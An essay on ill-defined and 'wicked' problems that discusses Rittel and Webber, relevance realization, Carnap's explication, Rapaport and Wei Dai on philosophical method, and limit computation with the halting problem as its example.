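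Rittel and Webber are right that a city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then easily correct it, but some policies are much easier to reverse. In a trial during the first seven months of 2006, Stockholm charged drivers for crossing into the inner city. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and most of the lost traffic returned when the charge ended. The city's voters then narrowly supported bringing the charge back. People had to pay the charges and rearrange their journeys during the trial, but it provided evidence before anyone had to make a permanent decision.

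Rittel and Webber also doubt that evidence can decide between explanations of a social problem. Suppose a city hires more police and crime still rises. Supporters can say that crime would have risen more without the extra police. Rittel and Webber conclude that the choice of explanation is "arbitrary in the logical sense". Sometimes, however, researchers can compare places with and without added police. After a terrorist attack in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government stationed police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions. The economists Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky (2004) found that car thefts fell by about 75% on the protected blocks relative to other blocks. The result concerns one crime in one city, but it tests a claim about what would have happened without the police.

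Other critics object to treating wickedness as a single condition. John Alford and Brian Head (2017) rate problems by how clear the problem and its solution are, and by how much the people involved differ in their knowledge, interests and values. A town may know how to stop a river flooding but disagree about who should pay, while doctors may all want to cure a disease that none of them understands. Negotiation might help the town and research might help the doctors, so calling both problems wicked isn't very informative. Robert Farrell and Cliff Hooker (2013) trace all ten properties to three sources: people's limited abilities, the complexity of the systems they deal with, and the role of values. They argue that scientists face all three as well.

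Limited abilities and complexity make a best answer hard to find, but when values conflict there may not be one. Rittel and Webber's argument is most convincing here. An optimisation model needs a space of solutions, a set of constraints and a measure of performance. Rittel and Webber think that choosing these is the wicked part of the problem, and very likely more essential than searching for the optimum. They accept that a plan can be optimal relative to a model, but deny that technical expertise is enough to choose the model. They recommend that the participants argue, and gradually form a picture of the problem and its solution. They also consider it morally objectionable to tame a wicked problem too early. But the argument has to end somehow, and somebody also has to choose the rule for ending it, such as a vote or a deadline.

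### Can an algorithm decide what is relevant?

A more general argument against formal methods comes from biology and cognitive science. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that before people can solve a problem, they have to decide which features of their situation are relevant, and so turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one. Even bacteria do something similar when they respond to food and toxins. Jaeger and colleagues claim that this process cannot be an algorithm, by which they mean a finite set of instructions that a computer could carry out. Their main premises are:

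1. Nobody can list in advance everything that might be relevant to a situation in the real world.
2. Relevant features have no general property in common.
3. Treating the choice of what to consider as an optimisation problem leads to a regress, because that problem needs its own list of things to consider.
4. An algorithm works only within categories that somebody has given it.
5. Living things nevertheless manage to judge what is relevant.

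On this view, rules of thumb don't solve the problem, because people have to pick out the relevant features of a situation before they can tell which rule suits it. Jaeger and colleagues' own explanation is that an organism has to keep itself alive, so some things are good or bad for it. It balances competing strategies, such as searching for new food and eating what it has already found. They argue that a machine has only the goals people give it.

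A procedure for finding the relevant features could exist even though nobody can list them all. For example, a program can count the words in any future novel, because a short rule covers every possible string of letters. Fixed categories also leave room for new concepts, just as the existing alphabet could spell the new words "gene" and "inflation". Jaeger and colleagues could reply that somebody had to choose the alphabet. But people don't choose their sense organs either. They get them from evolution, which Jaeger and colleagues think no algorithm can fully capture, so much of the dispute is about whether a program could imitate evolution closely enough.

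In decision theory, a fact is relevant if learning it could change which act is best. A traffic report, for example, is relevant to the traveller if it could move the probability of heavy traffic past two-thirds. This definition contradicts Jaeger and colleagues' claim that relevant features have nothing in common. But it applies only once the traveller has a decision table, and she needs some sense of what is relevant to draw one up, so the difficulty that led them to make the claim remains.

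A default can end this regress, as it can end the regress of choosing a rule. A program could start with a standard set of things to consider and change it when its predictions fail.

Jaeger and colleagues also compare their conclusion with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic and mechanically checkable proofs cannot prove some true statements. But for each such statement, there is a stronger system that proves it. By analogy, any formal theory of relevance might miss some cases, yet for each case there might be a theory that handles it.

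Jaeger and colleagues accept that an algorithm can mimic part of the process. Their argument would be unaffected even if a program picked out the same features as a careful person in every case tested, because the argument concerns what the process is, not how well a program can imitate its results. Their most plausible claim is that nobody can construct a universal formal theory of relevance. A program might still judge relevance well without one, just as people recognise faces without a theory of faces.

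Some researchers are already trying to formalise parts of the process. *Realize What Matters* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory as Jaeger and colleagues and turns it into computational principles for organising large amounts of information. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) presents a mathematical model of organisms that is meant to formalise judgements of relevance. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) treats values as filters that let an agent ignore most of its surroundings, which helps it avoid the *frame problem*, the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter. This work is compatible with the view of Jaeger and colleagues, who expect partial formalisations to work. But if relevance depends on the task, as *Realize What Matters* also holds, something still has to determine the task.

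### Pseudo-problems and conditional answers

Philosophers often disagree about whether a question has an answer at all. The logical positivists, a group of philosophers and scientists centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, held that many traditional questions only look like questions. In *Pseudoproblems in Philosophy* (1928), Rudolf Carnap imagined two geographers who travel to Africa to find out whether a certain mountain exists. One believes in a world independent of the mind and the other doesn't. They agree about the mountain's position, height and shape, and disagree only about whether it is "real" in a philosophical sense. Carnap concluded that their dispute has no factual content, because no observation could bear on it.

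If he was right, the geographers should drop the question instead of looking for the best answer. But the positivists needed a general test for which questions to drop. Their best-known test was that a statement of fact is meaningful only if experience could confirm it, and critics pointed out that experience doesn't seem able to confirm the test itself. A positivist can present the test as a proposal about how to use the word "meaningful", but people who find the disputed questions meaningful can then decline it.

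Rapaport (1982), in *Unsolvable Problems and Philosophical Progress*, notes that it isn't always easy to show that a problem is ill formed, and that even a well-formed problem may be unsolvable. It may have no answer, or it may have one that nobody can find, perhaps because the calculation would take 10¹⁰⁰ seconds or because the only document that records the answer is lost.

His mathematical example is the *continuum hypothesis*, which states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, neither prove nor refute it. Rapaport reports that mathematicians regard the question "Is it true?" as ill formed and ask instead whether the axioms settle it. In the terminology of completions, the original question is underdetermined, because some ways of extending the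 axioms make the hypothesis true and others make it false.

Rapaport thinks every solution depends on assumptions. Even a square plot of 4 square feet has sides 2 feet long only if we exclude −2, whose square is also 4. Someone defending free will can deny that every event has a cause, or claim that mental events are less strictly caused than physical ones. Critics may call these moves ad hoc, but Rapaport replies that they work for anyone willing to give up enough other beliefs. In his view, mathematics looks more solvable than philosophy because nearly everyone accepts its assumptions.

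Rapaport was answering the philosopher Benson Mates, who held that the traditional problems of philosophy are intelligible but absolutely insoluble. Mates pointed out that every proposed solution relies on something that most philosophers reject. Rapaport objects that whether a solution is correct doesn't depend on whether it is generally accepted. Physicists once accepted Newton's theory, which turned out to be incorrect, and geologists long rejected Alfred Wegener's correct claim that continents move.

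On this account, philosophers make progress when they discover which assumptions an answer needs. But solutions are too easy to find unless we restrict the assumptions, since we could conclude that we have free will simply by assuming it. Rapaport excludes assumptions that beg the question, but many remain, and a judge who wonders whether a thief could have acted otherwise needs to know which to accept. Where the reasons on both sides are equally good, Rapaport thinks it is not irrational to toss a coin, though the thief might reasonably object to being judged that way.

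### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

Rapaport lets people restate an ill-formed problem as long as they preserve its original intention. A child who asks for the largest number and is told there isn't one may still want an answer to the original question. Carnap was more willing to depart from the original. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he described *explication*, which replaces a vague concept with an exact one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws) and as simple as the other requirements allow. When zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, they gave up some similarity to everyday usage and got a concept of fish that supports many more generalisations.

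Carnap recognised that because the old concept is vague, there is no exact test of whether the new one is correct. People can ask only whether it is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals. Rittel and Webber later wrote much the same about policies. The requirements can also conflict. The fixed and relative definitions of poverty are both exact, and each fits some of what people mean by the word.

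P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication may change the subject. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says he wishes he understood the human heart. The book may be accurate, but the man was asking about something else. Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocket knife, useful for many purposes, but that a specialised tool does better at particular jobs. This is a good defence when people know what job they want the concept to do, but it is less helpful when, like the man in Strawson's example, they may not know what answer would satisfy them.

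When independent attempts to define an informal idea exactly agree with each other, that is some evidence that they haven't replaced it with a different idea. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others proposed very different exact definitions of what a person can calculate by following rules mechanically. All the definitions turned out to cover the same functions, and most mathematicians accept that they capture the informal idea. Attempts to define "fair" exactly haven't converged like this.

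### Philosophy as a slow, general method

Explication is one method among many, and philosophers disagree about when to use it. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai considers what people are doing when they try to answer questions for which they have no established method. He suggests that philosophy may be a completely general but very slow way of solving problems, and that people have therefore used it mainly to find faster methods, such as those of science, mathematics and decision theory, which they then apply to individual problems. Dai proposes using philosophy to work out how philosophy works. He fears that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas would waste much of what the future could offer.

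A proof can settle a dispute in mathematics, but Dai thinks there may be no fixed number of arguments and counterarguments that is enough to settle every dispute in philosophy. In his model, people propose ideas, evaluate them, and gradually change how they do both. A computer might learn from examples how to evaluate ideas. He expects it to be much harder for a computer to learn how to propose ideas or change its methods, because there are few examples of new philosophical ideas and nobody can directly observe how a philosopher's judgement changes.

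In the comments on the essay, one reader argued that philosophers are good at asking questions and separating out manageable pieces for the sciences, but bad at answering them. Someone else replied that philosophers propose plenty of answers but fail to convince each other.

Another objection was that we may have to solve many philosophical problems before we can recognise a general method for solving them. The method might then emerge from what the solutions have in common. Dai answered that a whole class of problems can be easier to understand than one of its members. For example, a programmer with a good decision theory could build a machine that solves a decision problem she doesn't understand herself.

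Another suggestion was to build better and better models of philosophical reasoning and check whether their conclusions match each other and those of careful human reasoning. Dai replied that all the models might fail on a class of problems that nobody had thought to test.

Dai returned to the subject in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), where a commenter doubted that there is any correct way to do philosophy, just as there may be no correct preferences. The commenter also argued that people reason badly through long chains of abstract thought unless they keep checking them against reality, and expected to learn more philosophy by building a company than by thinking in isolation. Dai agreed that there might be no correct method and wished that more people would study the possibility, but asked which philosophical questions building a company would clarify. The commenter named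 practical decision-making and personal values. Experience can correct beliefs about what works, and sometimes about what one enjoys, but making a profit doesn't show that profit was worth pursuing.

Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) collects his attempts to make neglected problems of this kind clear to other people. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, discusses the views of Williamson, a philosopher who has long argued that philosophy does not differ in kind from other forms of inquiry. If he is right, the lack of an established method may be a matter of degree, and philosophers may be able to borrow more from the sciences than Dai's contrast with mathematics suggests.

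### Answers that are right only in the end

Dai compares philosophy to a type of computer described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Unlike an ordinary program, which produces its answer and stops, Schmidhuber's machine may run for ever and keep editing its output. It solves a problem if it makes only finitely many changes and the final version is correct. The philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold had each published the underlying idea, now called *limit computation*, in 1965.

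The standard example is the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly for every program and then stop. But a simple procedure is eventually right in every case:

1. Answer "no".
2. Run the program one step at a time.
3. If the program stops, change the answer to "yes".

The procedure changes its answer at most once. If the program stops after a million steps, the answer is wrong until then and correct from then on. If the program never stops, the answer is correct from the start.

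A "no" could always change to a "yes", which is final. For example, a program could search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, answering "no" until it finds one and then stopping with a "yes". Researchers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, so the answer is still "no". That answer may be right, but running the program for longer will never confirm it. Confirming it would take a proof of the conjecture from outside the procedure.

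No program can calculate how long we need to wait, either. If one could, we could run any program for that long, and if it hadn't halted by then, we would know it never would. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

With other limit procedures, no one ever knows that an answer is final. Suppose someone watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s that eventually settles on one digit. If she always guesses that it will settle on the latest digit, she will be wrong only finitely often, but she will never know that it has settled. Philosophy is more like this case, because a new argument might always reopen a question.

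Limit computation therefore defines success without a stopping test. A procedure can be certain to reach the correct answer even if nobody will ever know that it has done so. This weakens the argument against formal treatment that Rittel and Webber base on the lack of a stopping rule. However, the guarantee is of limited use to someone who has to act on a particular day, because the current answer may still be wrong. Some problems are too hard even for limit computation. For example, no limit procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program stops on every input.

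The definition of success also assumes that there is a correct answer. Each program either stops or doesn't, whatever the procedure's current answer is. An answer can be stable without being correct. A procedure that always answered "no" would never change its answer, but it would be wrong about every program that stops. A comment on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* gives the example of the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, which, according to the commenter, philosophers accepted for 2,300 years until Edmund Gettier found counterexamples. For instance, someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock may have a justified true belief, but doesn't seem to know the time.

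When a city weighs drivers' time against residents' sleep, there may be no fact for the discussion to converge on, as there is when the question is whether a program stops. We could define the right answer as whatever people would agree on if they discussed the question for long enough, as the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined truth in terms of what investigators would eventually agree on. A stable answer would then be correct by definition. But two groups with different values might settle on different answers, and a group might never stop changing its answer. Somebody would also have to specify who takes part and what rules they follow, and different choices could make different answers correct.
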